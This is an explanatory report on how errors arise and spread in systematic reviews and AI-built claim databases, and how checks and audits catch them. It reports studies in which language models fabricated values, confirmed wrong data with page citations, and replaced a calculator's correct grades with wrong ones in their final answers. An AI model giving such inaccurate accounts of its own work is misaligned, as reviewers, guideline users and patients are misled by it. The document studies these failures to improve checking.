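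Errors are rarely independent, though. A confusing table in one paper tends to cause several errors at once, so at the same overall error rate, more of the other papers' records are correct. In the extreme case, if the ten records behind each conclusion were either all right or all wrong, 93% of conclusions would be free of errors, compared with 48% if errors were independent.

### The kind of error matters more than the number

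This example adds two more trials to the first invented trial of the winter tablet, here called trial A. Fixed-effect pooling assumes that all the trials estimate the same effect. It averages the logarithms of their risk ratios, giving each the usual weight of 1 divided by its variance (the squared standard error).

| Trial | Infections, tablet and placebo | Risk ratio | Logarithm | Variance | Weight |
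|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/100 and 20/100 | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.113 | 8.8 |
| B | 30/250 and 45/250 | 0.67 | −0.405 | 0.048 | 21.0 |
| C | 8/80 and 12/80 | 0.67 | −0.405 | 0.183 | 5.5 |

pooled logarithm = (8.8 × −0.511 + 21.0 × −0.405 + 5.5 × −0.405) / 35.3 = −0.43

The pooled risk ratio is e^−0.43, or 0.65. The standard error is 1/√35.3, or 0.168, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.90. The whole interval is below 1, so a reviewer would probably conclude that the tablet prevents infections.

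Now suppose an extractor makes one mistake with trial B.

| Mistake | Numbers wrong or missing, out of 12 | Pooled risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.65 (0.47 to 0.90) |
| Records 33 infections on the tablet instead of 30 | 1 | 0.69 (0.50 to 0.95) |
| Swaps the tablet and placebo groups | 2 | 1.05 (0.76 to 1.46) |
| Leaves out the trial | 4 | 0.62 (0.37 to 1.05) |

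Leaving out the trial would cost the extractor the most marks in an ordinary accuracy test, but it hardly changes the estimate. The interval becomes wider and now includes 1, so the reviewer would call the evidence inconclusive. Swapping the groups makes only two numbers wrong, because both groups have 250 people, yet the benefit disappears. The logarithm for trial B changes from −0.405 to +0.405, and trial B has about 60% of the total weight:

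(8.8 × −0.511 + 21.0 × 0.405 + 5.5 × −0.405) / 35.3 = 0.05, and e^0.05 = 1.05

An extractor could easily make this mistake if one paper puts the placebo group in the first column and the others put it in the second. Misplaced numbers like these are also hard to notice. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes a test in which researchers deliberately swapped columns and rows in a table of extracted data, then asked a model to check it. The model missed all 40 incorrect cells that resulted and cited page numbers to confirm the wrong values.

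Omissions are usually more common. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, they made up 83 of o3-mini's 164 errors. An omission does less damage than a swap if the missing trials resemble the rest. But if the extractor tends to miss results that appear only in a supplement, and those are mostly disappointing, the pooled estimate will be too favourable.

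### Errors in published reviews

Human reviewers have been making such mistakes for decades. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked the data in 201 systematic reviews of treatments' harmful effects against the trials' publications, registry entries and company websites. They could not reproduce the data for 1,762 of 10,386 trials (17.0%). At least one such trial appeared in 66.8% of the 829 meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews.

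The meta-analyses in this set averaged between 12 and 13 trials each. If errors were independent and every meta-analysis had the average size, about 90% would have contained at least one error. The actual share was lower, partly because the sizes varied and probably also because errors clustered.

In 526 of the 1,762, the reviewers had defined the outcome so vaguely that nobody could tell where their numbers came from, so these may not have been wrong. Another 867 were wrong numbers. One review recorded 482 cases of heart failure in a trial that had 68, because someone had copied the number of patients who stopped treatment due to toxic effects. In another 221, the trial had not reported the outcome and the reviewers had assumed that nobody experienced it. Only 33 had data in the wrong group.

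Xu and colleagues then corrected the data and repeated the calculations for 288 meta-analyses that had errors but none of the vague outcomes.

| Change after correction | Meta-analyses, out of 288 |
|---|---|
| Estimate changed by at least 20% | 37 (12.8%) |
| Estimate changed by at least 50% | 13 (4.5%) |
| Statistical significance changed | 19 (6.6%) |
| Direction of the effect changed | 10 (3.5%) |

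Most conclusions therefore survived, even though every one of these meta-analyses contained an error. In one exception, an apparent harm disappeared once the data error was corrected. The odds ratio fell from 3.82, with a confidence interval entirely above 1, to 0.93, with an interval that included 1.

Estimates of harmful effects are unusually sensitive to mistakes because harms tend to be rare. If two people die in one group of 50 and one dies in another group of 50, the risk ratio is 2. Miscounting a single death can reduce it to 1. Earlier studies of outcomes measured on a scale, such as pain scores, found that extraction errors made little difference, so the results for adverse events may be close to the worst case for medical data.

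*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes an update of 12 Cochrane reviews in which a machine, otto-SR, corrected the record but might also have introduced errors. It searched through 146,276 citations and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After two people checked its screening and extraction, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. These three changes reflect the added studies as well as any corrected data, and some of those studies may have come out after the original reviews. Because people checked otto-SR's work, the test doesn't show what would have happened if its errors had gone straight into the analysis.

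### Trials that should not have been there

Other errors start in the trials themselves. In the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,330 randomised trials that journals or authors had retracted, usually because of problems with the data. They found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of these trials. They then removed the retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses and recalculated the results.

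The effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, statistical significance in 16.0%, and size by more than half in 15.7%. A smaller review reported by GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, found that significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses, or about 10%.

Some of these changes would have happened after removing any trial. For example, the invented meta-analysis above also stops being significant without trial B, which was sound. Changes of direction are harder to explain this way, but they can happen when an estimate is already close to no effect. Small meta-analyses were the most vulnerable, with the odds of a change in direction 2.6 times as high for ten studies as for 20 or more.

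Sixty-eight of the reviews had at least one result that changed drastically, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those reviews. The guidelines were not necessarily wrong, because they may not have relied on the results that changed. For example, one review had found more nausea with the drug droperidol than with granisetron, based on 19 trials (risk ratio 1.36). Only three trials remained after the retractions, and they showed no clear difference (0.94, interval 0.67 to 1.33). A guideline on nausea after surgery cited the review but did not use that result.

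Database builders can learn more from the 38% of reviews that appeared after a journal had already retracted one of their trials, because the reviewers could have checked for the retraction. BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the study, warns that retractions cover only a small part of the flawed evidence in circulation and can take years. The median delay in VITALITY was 21 months.

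### When models carry out the whole analysis

Several recent systems extract data, pool them, grade the evidence and write the report. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through such systems on seven published reviews. One review covered trials of removing clots from the brain after a large stroke. The task was to record deaths within 90 days, but OpenHands, a general-purpose AI agent, recorded deaths in hospital. The wrong numbers went into the final report under the 90-day heading.

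| Outcome | Deaths, clot removal | Deaths, medical treatment alone | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital (recorded by mistake) | 42/178 (24%) | 44/174 (25%) | 0.93 |
| Within 90 days (correct) | 68/177 (38%) | 71/171 (42%) | 0.93 |

The risk ratios happen to be the same, so a meta-analysis of ratios would barely have changed, but a patient who wanted to know the chance of dying within three months would have been badly misled. The same error can therefore be harmless to one conclusion and serious for another.

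In a second stroke trial, a system called meta-pipe recorded that 58 patients died or needed constant care after clot removal, when the correct number was 36. The error made the risk ratio 61% too high and carried over into the statistics and the text. A third system, OpenAI's Codex, found only one of six studies for another outcome, which left too few results to pool, so it could not complete a certainty rating. In this case, a user can at least see that something is missing.

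A report can be wrong even when the records behind it are correct. Xie and colleagues tested their system with some of its usual constraints removed. In one run, the model used a calculator eight times while grading evidence. The calculator gave the right label each time, but the model replaced four of the labels with wrong ones in its final answer.

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, measured how much extraction errors changed a scientific result. They had six open-weight models extract data from 90 papers on intercropping, growing two crops in the same field. The original researchers had asked whether crops make better use of the land when their growing seasons overlap less. The human-extracted data from the same 90 papers gave a positive slope of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.41), indicating that they do.

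The extracted data were poor, averaging at most 0.58 out of 1 on a measure similar to F1. Even so, when the models read each paper and filled in the table directly, all six datasets gave a positive slope, and five were statistically significant. The models recovered the direction of the effect much better than its size, which they generally overestimated. The closest estimate was 0.295, but its confidence interval included zero.

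Some of the overestimation may come from missing papers, since each model returned nothing for between 4 and 42 of the 90. Leaving out papers also changed the human estimate, which was 0.21 for the full set of 100 papers and 0.29 for the 90 used in the test.

Splitting the task into more steps usually made the results worse. Lu and colleagues also tried having a team of AI agents revise an initial extraction, and found that early mistakes could carry into later steps. The agents produced eight records for a paper that contained three, and fifteen for another that contained two.

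Other results are more encouraging. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoSynthesis* that their automated system's pooled estimates were similar to experts', although they applied it to only a few dozen studies. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested models on preparing survey data. The best model's datasets gave exactly the right coefficients in all six regressions that the researchers repeated. The worst model's data looked plausible and its programs ran without warnings, so the researchers found the errors only by comparing the data cell by cell with the correct version.

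### How a weak claim became an accepted fact

Errors can spread through citations, without any calculation. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, through 242 papers. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres abnormally contain β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, or the molecules from which it forms.

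Of the ten most important papers with data on this question, four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory. The other six contradicted or weakened it, including two from that laboratory. Over the following years, the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten.

Much of the claim's spread came through review articles, which other papers cited as support even though they contained no new data. Greenberg counted the citation chains linking one paper to another and found that 63% passed through the same review. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive chains and 28 critical ones.

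Some citations also misstated their sources. One study found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Another paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited this as fact, stating that the deposits come before other damage, although nobody had done a new experiment.

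A claim database could reproduce this distortion. Counting every citation as a vote would give 636 in favour and 21 against, while counting only the ten papers with data would give four in favour and six against. Greenberg simulated a fairer literature in which every supportive statement also cited the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became as authoritative as the supportive ones by his measure.

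Greenberg studied only one case, which he chose himself, and did not test whether the claim was true. Selective citation also occurs elsewhere. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from this chemical, which is used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not.

### One finding counted several times

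Two of the four supportive papers in Greenberg's network probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Counting the same data twice makes evidence look stronger than it is. Trial A alone has a confidence interval of 0.31 to 1.16, which includes 1. If the database stores the trial twice, under the titles of two articles, its weight doubles from 8.8 to 17.6. The pooled ratio is still 0.60, but the interval narrows to 0.38 to 0.96, so the result becomes statistically significant without any new patient data.

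Experienced reviewers also make the mistake of counting one trial as two. One of the meta-analyses that Xu, Yu and colleagues checked included two publications on severe rash as separate studies when both described the same trial. To avoid this, Xie and colleagues had their system group all the reports of a study before extracting anything. The system recovered 93% of the companion reports in their test.

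Reports that share a trial number are easier to match than papers that repeat a finding in prose. Even the references may not show the connection. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about a paper from a second paper but cite only the original. If the second paper misdescribed the finding, these authors may repeat the mistake while appearing to have checked the original, and five such papers would look like five independent readings of it.

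Language models can add further copies of an error. Suppose a database records that the tablet also protects children, which the trial never tested. A model uses that record to answer a question, someone puts the answer in a review article, and another model extracts the claim from the article. The database now has two records that agree, each with an exact quotation from a real source. A third model that checks for agreement between sources would assign the claim higher confidence than the first did.

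People can also exploit this process on purpose by planting text in documents that they expect models to read.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Random errors matter less as the number of records grows. Suppose each recorded value is typically off by 20%, and is as likely to be too high as too low. The average of 25 such values is typically off by only 20%/√25, or 4%. But if every value is 20% too high, so is the average, whether there are 25 records or 2,500. Adding records then makes the result more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong answer.

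Xu, Yu and colleagues found some evidence that errors cancel out across meta-analyses. When they corrected the 288 meta-analyses, the estimate fell in 151 and rose in 137. But of the 37 estimates that changed by at least 20%, 26 rose. Eight of the ten changes in direction, however, were from apparent harm to apparent benefit, so the errors had no consistent overall tendency. Even if errors balance out across many meta-analyses, they can still mislead someone who relies on only one.

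Random mistakes can still bias a result in one direction. Suppose an extractor swaps the treatment and control groups in a random 10% of trials of equal size. Each swap reverses the sign of that trial's log risk ratio, so the average log risk ratio is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times what it should be. A true risk ratio of 0.65 would come out at about 0.71, however many trials there were.

If a trial did not report an outcome, recording it as zero events usually pulls the result towards no effect as well, at least when the groups are the same size. Models that fill in blank fields, as GPT-4o did with the insomnia trials, may be prone to this error. Other one-sided errors make findings look stronger. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested often turned a limited result into a general one, and a database built from such summaries would overstate many studies in the same way.

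A human team usually includes people with different habits, but one model with one set of instructions may process every paper in a database. If the instructions define an outcome badly, the same mistake can affect thousands of records. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Helms Andersen and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Elicit made only one identical error, but in Lu and colleagues' test, models from four developers mostly overestimated the same effect.

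### When a correction reaches every conclusion

To correct a conclusion, a database needs both provenance, which links the conclusion back to its source records, and links from each record to everything that depends on it.

Suppose someone discovers the swapped groups in trial B. If the database stores the pooled result with a list of the records used to calculate it, a program can find the result and recalculate it, correcting 1.05 to 0.65. It can then mark the certainty rating for review and flag any summary that relied on the old number. A program can redo arithmetic safely, but someone has to rewrite a sentence such as "the tablet has no effect", and the database should label that sentence as out of date until they do.

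The correction will miss any copy without such a link. If a review article repeated the wrong result and the database stored that as a separate claim, fixing trial B would leave the repeated claim untouched. *Micropublications*, a format proposed partly in response to Greenberg's work, addresses this by linking each scientific claim through its citations to the original data and methods. The links also have to lead to the right source. If an author takes a claim from a paper that introduced a mistake but cites only the original paper, readers can't trace the mistake to where it began.

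The database needs regular updates on retractions and corrections to catch errors in the sources themselves. If it links records to the pooled results that use them, it could flag every result that includes a retracted trial on the day the retraction notice appears. The same links would help find claims that rest on a benchmark researchers later discredit, provided each record names the benchmark and its version.

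Conclusions are harder to correct once people use them outside the database. A guideline committee may have copied the old figure into a PDF, or a company may have trained a model on it. Published criticism doesn't necessarily solve this. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* describes how researchers often keep citing entrenched claims approvingly despite known flaws.

Provenance is least useful for omissions. If the extractor never recorded trial B, there is no record to correct or link to follow. The database would have to store the question behind each conclusion, including which studies qualify, and repeat the search whenever someone adds a record. Otherwise, someone could add trial B later without changing the old result of 0.62, with an interval that includes 1.

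## Which errors do human checkers and second models catch?

An error in a database can be corrected everywhere at once, but only after someone has found it. Usually, a person compares the model's entries with the paper. Some researchers have also tried using a second model, either to replace the human checker or to narrow down what that person has to check. These checks catch many wrong entries, but they are much less effective at catching omissions and mistakes that both models make.

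### A model extracts and a person checks

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested human checking in six ongoing systematic reviews, on subjects such as bereavement care and hospital infections. For each of 63 studies, one team extracted the data in the traditional way. In the other team, Claude extracted the data first and a person verified it. Blinded judges settled the differences. The table shows errors as a share of all 9,341 data elements. The breakdown by error type comes from a talk by Gartlehner.

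| Error | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| All incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The two methods were about equally prone to major errors, which could lead to a false conclusion. Claude with a checker made fewer errors overall, but the size of that advantage is less certain than the published confidence interval suggests. The interval for the 9.0% is 8.4% to 9.6%, which is about what you would get if all 9,341 items were independent. However, errors tend to cluster within studies, and there were only 63 studies. The judges also checked only the disagreements, so both columns leave out errors that both teams made.

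Gartlehner and colleagues compared finished tables, so their results don't show what share of Claude's errors the checkers caught. The checkers clearly missed some, because about 75 fabricated items remained in the checked data even though every entry could be compared with the paper. The human team's data also contained fabricated items, so Claude may not have produced all 75.

The reported precision of 99.2% could also mislead a user into thinking that fewer than one entry in a hundred was wrong. Misplaced values cannot have been counted as errors, because the 1.8% of items in the wrong place would alone have lowered precision to 98.2% or less.

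The main gain was time. The median time per study fell from 125 minutes to 84, but the change varied widely between reviews. It fell from 113 minutes to 45 in the review of tobacco use, but rose from 60 to 85 in the review of nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery. These were Claude models from 2023 and 2024, and a better first extraction should leave the checker less to correct.

When a model extracts the data, human checking takes up most of the remaining time, so getting the model's full speed means giving up most of the checking. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* gives an average of 4.5 minutes per article for the model alone, 64.5 minutes with human verification and about 240 minutes for extraction by hand.

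### Why omissions get past a checker

Suppose a model correctly records the infections from the report of the invented tablet trial but overlooks a sentence about nine people who stopped taking the tablet because of nausea. A checker compares each record with the passage behind it and approves them all. Nothing on the screen leads to the overlooked sentence, so the checker would have to read the whole paper to find it, which is the work the model was meant to save.

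The Claude 3.7 Sonnet test covered 106 variables, so a checker who spends an hour on an article has about 34 seconds for each. That is enough time to compare a number with a table, but rarely enough to search a paper and its supplement for a result that may not exist.

After the check by Gartlehner and colleagues, about 60% of the remaining errors were missed data, even though their teams worked from a set list of items. A database that records whatever a paper claims has no such list, so its checkers would probably miss more.

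Checking can also make the remaining errors harder to see. Suppose a paper contains 100 facts worth recording, and a model omits eight and gets four wrong. If the checker corrects 90% of the wrong entries but finds only 20% of the omissions, 0.4 wrong entries and 6.4 omissions remain on average. The total falls from 12 to 6.8, but almost every entry is now correct, so a user who looks up a few of them will conclude that the database is nearly perfect.

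A second person who extracts the data independently does better against omissions, because they make their own list before seeing anyone else's. Gartlehner collects error rates from earlier studies of human extraction:

| Method | Errors |
|---|---|
| One person | 34% to 36% |
| One person, with a second who checks | 16% to 24% |
| Two people who work independently | 14% to 16% |

The rates come from different studies, so the gap between the last two rows is only a rough guide. It agrees with the direct comparison that Mathes and colleagues described, in which independent extraction was more accurate but slower. A database could use a version of independent extraction that takes less work, in which the checker writes down a paper's main results before opening the model's records.

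In *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, a 2026 review of research on childhood illness, Microsoft's Copilot with GPT-5 extracted the data, and two people checked it in turn. They made minor amendments for 43 of 76 publications (57%), mostly to make descriptions consistent or to calculate figures the papers hadn't reported. These changes show that the checkers were paying attention and suggest that they found few serious errors. But a count of changes doesn't measure how many errors both checkers missed.

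### Do warnings make people check more carefully?

People may also accept a model's text because checking it is tiring. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information about sources would change this. Its interface splits a chatbot's answer into claims and matches them with claims that a model has extracted from the papers. It marks any claim without support and lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which an ordinary source link would not show.

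Twenty-six researchers at NASA each did two editing tasks, one with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that had source links. The tasks were to edit a 300-word AI draft comparing four papers on Mars exploration and to edit an AI-written defence of one of those papers against its critics. The suggested time was about 20 minutes per task.

| Measure (average) | Source links | PaperTrail |
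|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to the AI draft, where 1 means unchanged | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they kept just as much of its text. More than half mentioned having little time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The interface also took about 90 seconds to answer a question, and some participants found it cluttered.

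This is limited evidence of careless checking, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how many words people changed, not how many errors they caught. Someone who checked the draft thoroughly and found it sound would have changed nothing, and someone who corrected a serious error by changing one number would barely have affected the score. With 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The participants had no stake in the text, whereas the author of a review has to answer for it.

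PaperTrail's list of omissions was incomplete, so a user who relied on it to find every omission would have missed some. In tests on two existing datasets, its extraction method recovered 62% of the reference claims in one and 88% in the other.

In earlier experiments that Martin-Boyle and colleagues review, explanations tended to make people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not the answers were right. Verifiable sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, and highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's answer helped them catch errors. Some other measures, such as withholding the direct answer, reduced over-reliance but often took more time. For a claim database, these results favour showing the exact source passage beside each record over adding a model's explanation of why the record is right.

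Researchers could measure how well people check entries by planting known errors among correct ones and counting how many they find. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a planned test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials, includes a similar experiment with the model as the checker. The researchers will give Claude a mix of its own correct and incorrect entries and ask it to verify them against the papers. If Claude misses an error, they will point to the entry and see whether it can correct it.

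### Letting two models compare answers

A second model can work like a second human extractor. Both models read the paper separately, and a person checks only the items where they differ. This saves the most time if the models agree often and are nearly always right when they do.

In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now long out of date, each extracted 23 variables from a test set of 17 publications. They gave the same answer for 342 items, and 94% of those answers were correct. Disagreement was a good warning sign of error, since on the other 49 items GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

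The researchers then showed each model the other's answer and asked for a critique. The models came to agree on 25 of the 49 items, and 19 of those shared answers (76%) were correct. The table shows how this would affect a database if a person correctly settled every remaining disagreement.

| Procedure | Items for a person to settle | Errors left, out of 391 items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 0 | About 50 |
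| Two models, no critique | 49 | About 20 |
| Two models, then critique | 24 | About 26 |

Comparing the models' answers removed more than half of GPT-4 Turbo's errors. Adding a critique step halved the human checker's work, but it also led the models to agree on six wrong answers, which nobody would then check. Agreement after the critique was much less reliable than agreement before it, so a database should record whether the models agreed before the critique or only after it.

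### When both models fail on the same item

Vivekanantha and colleagues tried the same idea with newer models. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 48 fields from each of eight studies, 384 in total, of children and teenagers who needed a second operation on a torn knee ligament. Two medical students and a surgical resident prepared the reference answers. The resident then graded the models' answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, knowing they came from models. For example, an answer that gave the right average but omitted the range counted as partially correct.

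Adding up the counts in their first table of results, with "fell short" covering both partially correct and incorrect answers, gives this picture:

| | Gemini fully correct | Gemini fell short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 fully correct | 315 | 13 | 328 |
| GPT-5.2 fell short | 11 | 45 | 56 |
| Total | 326 | 58 | 384 |

If the models' failures were independent, the expected number of fields on which both fell short would be:

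384 × (56/384) × (58/384) = 8.5

The actual number was 45, more than five times as many. Gemini fell short on 80% of the fields where GPT-5.2 fell short, compared with 4% of the fields where GPT-5.2 was fully correct.

Some overlap in the models' errors is expected because some fields are harder than others. Both models also had the same instructions and strict marking. The shared failures were concentrated in certain papers. One study accounted for 11 of the 28 fields that both models got partially correct, and another for six of the 15 that both got wrong. If the human reference answer was wrong, correct answers from both models would have been marked as errors. The overlap is therefore partly a result of the test, but a database would also have hard fields and ambiguous instructions.

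A person who settled only the disagreements between the models would have left about 28 to 43 faulty fields, depending on whether the models' wrong answers matched. GPT-5.2 alone got 56 fields wrong or incomplete, so this is an improvement, but smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent. Most of the faults were missing details, and when both models leave out the same detail, such as a range, they agree and the field isn't flagged.

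The overlap won't be this large everywhere. GPT-4o and Elicit made only one identical error in the test mentioned earlier. But a model from a different company may still make the same mistakes, so people who build a database need to measure the overlap on their own documents.

At least one of the models was fully correct on 339 fields (315 + 13 + 11), or 88.3%, a result Vivekanantha and colleagues emphasise. But a database user needs one answer, and on 24 of those fields only one model had it. Choosing between the models at random would give about 327 correct fields, the same as using either model alone. The 339 is an upper limit, reached only if someone chose the right answer every time, which usually means going back to the paper.

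### An exact copy of a wrong number

The same paper also contains an error that none of these checks would catch. According to the abstract, at least one model was fully correct on 365 of the 384 fields (95.1%), but the paper's table gives 339. The counts for the six types of information also add up to 339 (32 + 74 + 30 + 47 + 54 + 102).

The 95.1% is also inconsistent with the results for the eight individual studies, which range from 72.9% to 95.8%. Each study has the same number of fields, so the average would be only 92.9% even if every study but the lowest had reached 95.8%.

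The difference matters because it means both models fell short on 45 fields rather than 19. A faithful extractor would still store the wrong figure, because it appears in the abstract, the results and the discussion. A quotation would match it exactly, so a support grader would approve it, and a second model would probably copy it too. Someone has to add up the table to find the error, because a program that checked only the percentage would correctly calculate 365/384 as 95.1%.

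A database could have a model or a program do this routinely for important numbers. When the sums disagree, the record should keep both figures and note the conflict, because it may not be obvious which is right.

Different versions of a paper can also disagree. The preprint of *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, by Gartlehner and colleagues, reports 98.9% precision for the AI-assisted method. The journal version reports 99.2% for that method and 98.9% for human-only extraction. The preprint concluded that a language model can improve accuracy, while the journal version concluded more cautiously that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative" to human extraction. A checker who compared a record with the preprint would approve a number and a conclusion that the researchers had since revised.

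### What the guidance for reviewers requires

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence have set joint conditions for using AI in evidence syntheses, which between them they publish on health, social policy and the environment (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Besides meeting the conditions on human oversight and responsibility mentioned earlier, reviewers must show that AI won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review.

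Reviewers must also disclose any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including extracting data and rating the evidence. The disclosure should cover:

- the tool, its version and the date of use;
- the purpose, and the evidence that the tool is good enough for it;
- any steps the reviewers took to verify the output;
- the tool's limitations, and any financial interest the reviewers have in it.

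The position lets reviewers use their judgement about risk. They should consider who will use the review and how much harm an error could do, and may need to pilot a tool on their own material first. AI can also make a review safer when one person would otherwise work alone. For example, a person who screens abstracts alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and a model could act as the second reader.

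The RAISE guidance, which the four organisations support, is more specific about language models. Flemyng explains in *Right tool, right job* that it currently advises reviewers to "proceed with mitigations" when using any of them. Reviewers must either have people verify the output or validate the tool within their own review. Warning signs include a tool evaluated only by its developer and output that nobody can audit.

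Verification means checking a tool's outputs for errors, while validation means testing whether the tool performs well enough on the review at hand. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, list data extraction and quality assessment among the tasks that need validation. If a tool passes, reviewers may not have to check every entry. RAISE is stricter about combining results. According to *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by the review software company Nested Knowledge, RAISE does not accept language models for pooling numbers across studies, but it allows them to write the code for the analysis.

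Reviewers don't yet agree on how accurate AI extraction needs to be. Cochrane has set its own limits for CESAR, a project that compares AI tools with traditional methods in about 15 review updates. It will drop an extraction tool if recall is below 92% or more than 3% of items contain major errors. It will also drop a tool if the confidence interval shows that the tool is unlikely to reach Cochrane's targets of 97% recall and at most 2% major errors. Cochrane planned to have results in the latter part of 2026.

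These limits are so demanding that both methods tested by Gartlehner and colleagues would have failed on recall and on major errors. Recall was 89.4% for Claude with a human checker and 86.5% for people alone. Both had major error rates below 3%, but even the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 2.2% and 2.4%, were above 2%. A strict limit makes sense for a new tool, but a tool that fails it could still be better than the human procedure it would replace.

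### How many records should an audit cover?

People could not check every record in a large claim database, but they could check a random sample and estimate the error rate from it.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no errors. If 1% of all the records were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no errors, dividing three by its size gives the approximate upper limit, so 100 records give a limit of about 3% and 1,000 give about 0.3%. The size of the database hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample.

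The limit rises if the auditor finds errors:

| Errors found in 300 records | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

These limits apply only to errors the auditor can see. If the auditor notices half of the misplaced values, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that the true rate of misplaced values is below about 2%. An auditor who compares each record with its source passage would also approve the 95.1% in the knee surgery paper.

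Finding omissions requires a different sample, because a sample of database records can't include the missing ones. The auditor has to choose papers at random, extract their results without looking at the database, and compare the two lists. Checking 300 records at two minutes each takes ten hours, whereas extracting 30 papers by hand at the median of 125 minutes each takes more than 60 hours.

Checking thirty papers also provides less information than the number of results in them suggests, because omissions can cluster within a paper. If each paper contains ten results, the auditor compares 300 items, but a model that overlooks one supplement may miss everything in it. In the extreme case, where the model finds either all of a paper's results or none, the effective sample is only 30, and a perfect score would show only that the omission rate is below about 10%. For the same reason, an auditor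 who checks existing records should draw them from many papers.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one kind of record. Suppose that kind makes up 5% of the database and is wrong 10% of the time. A sample of 300 records would include about 15 of these, and the chance that all 15 are correct is 0.9^15, or 21%. If users depend on these records, they need their own sample. The builders also need a new audit whenever they change the model or the instructions, or add a new kind of document, because a good result for clinical trials gives little assurance about forum posts.

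## What have claim databases achieved in other fields?

A claim database can contain many errors and still attract users. Researchers used SemMedDB, a collection of relations between medical concepts, for more than a decade, although in a test about three in ten of the relations its program extracted were wrong. Papers with Code, which recorded machine learning results, also had many users, but Meta closed it in 2025.

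Several newer databases use language models to extract claims. They are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last, but a few tests compare them with other ways of searching the literature.

### SemMedDB and its 130 million relations

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs PubMed, built the SemMedDB database with a program called SemRep. SemRep applies hand-written rules to titles and abstracts, normally one sentence at a time, and produces records with a subject, a relation and an object. From the phrase "vertical banded gastroplasty for morbid obesity", it records that this operation TREATS obesity. The word "for" triggers the rule, and a separate list of permitted combinations confirms that a procedure can treat a disease. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* reports 1,366 trigger rules and 7,398 permitted combinations.

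Unlike the claim record for the invented tablet trial, these records have no fields for dose, comparison group or size of effect, so that trial would be recorded as "tablet PREVENTS infection". SemRep also translates each phrase into a standard medical vocabulary, which can change the meaning. In one of the developers' examples, a phrase about the contribution of stem cells to kidney repair becomes a record that stem cells affect wound healing.

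The developers tested SemRep on 500 sentences in which annotators had marked 1,371 relations. Under strict scoring, precision was 55% and recall was 34%. When the developers accepted interchangeable concepts and ignored mistakes in the annotations, precision rose to 69% and recall to 42%. In a second test, on chemicals that cause diseases, precision was 90% but recall was only 24%, partly because more than a quarter of the relations spanned several sentences.

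The final version of SemMedDB contains 130,480,195 relations from 37,233,341 PubMed entries, according to NLM's *SemMedDB Database Download*. If the more lenient scores held for the whole database, about 40 million of those relations would be wrong, and SemRep would have missed about 124 million others. These estimates rest on only 500 sentences, but the errors clearly number in the tens of millions.

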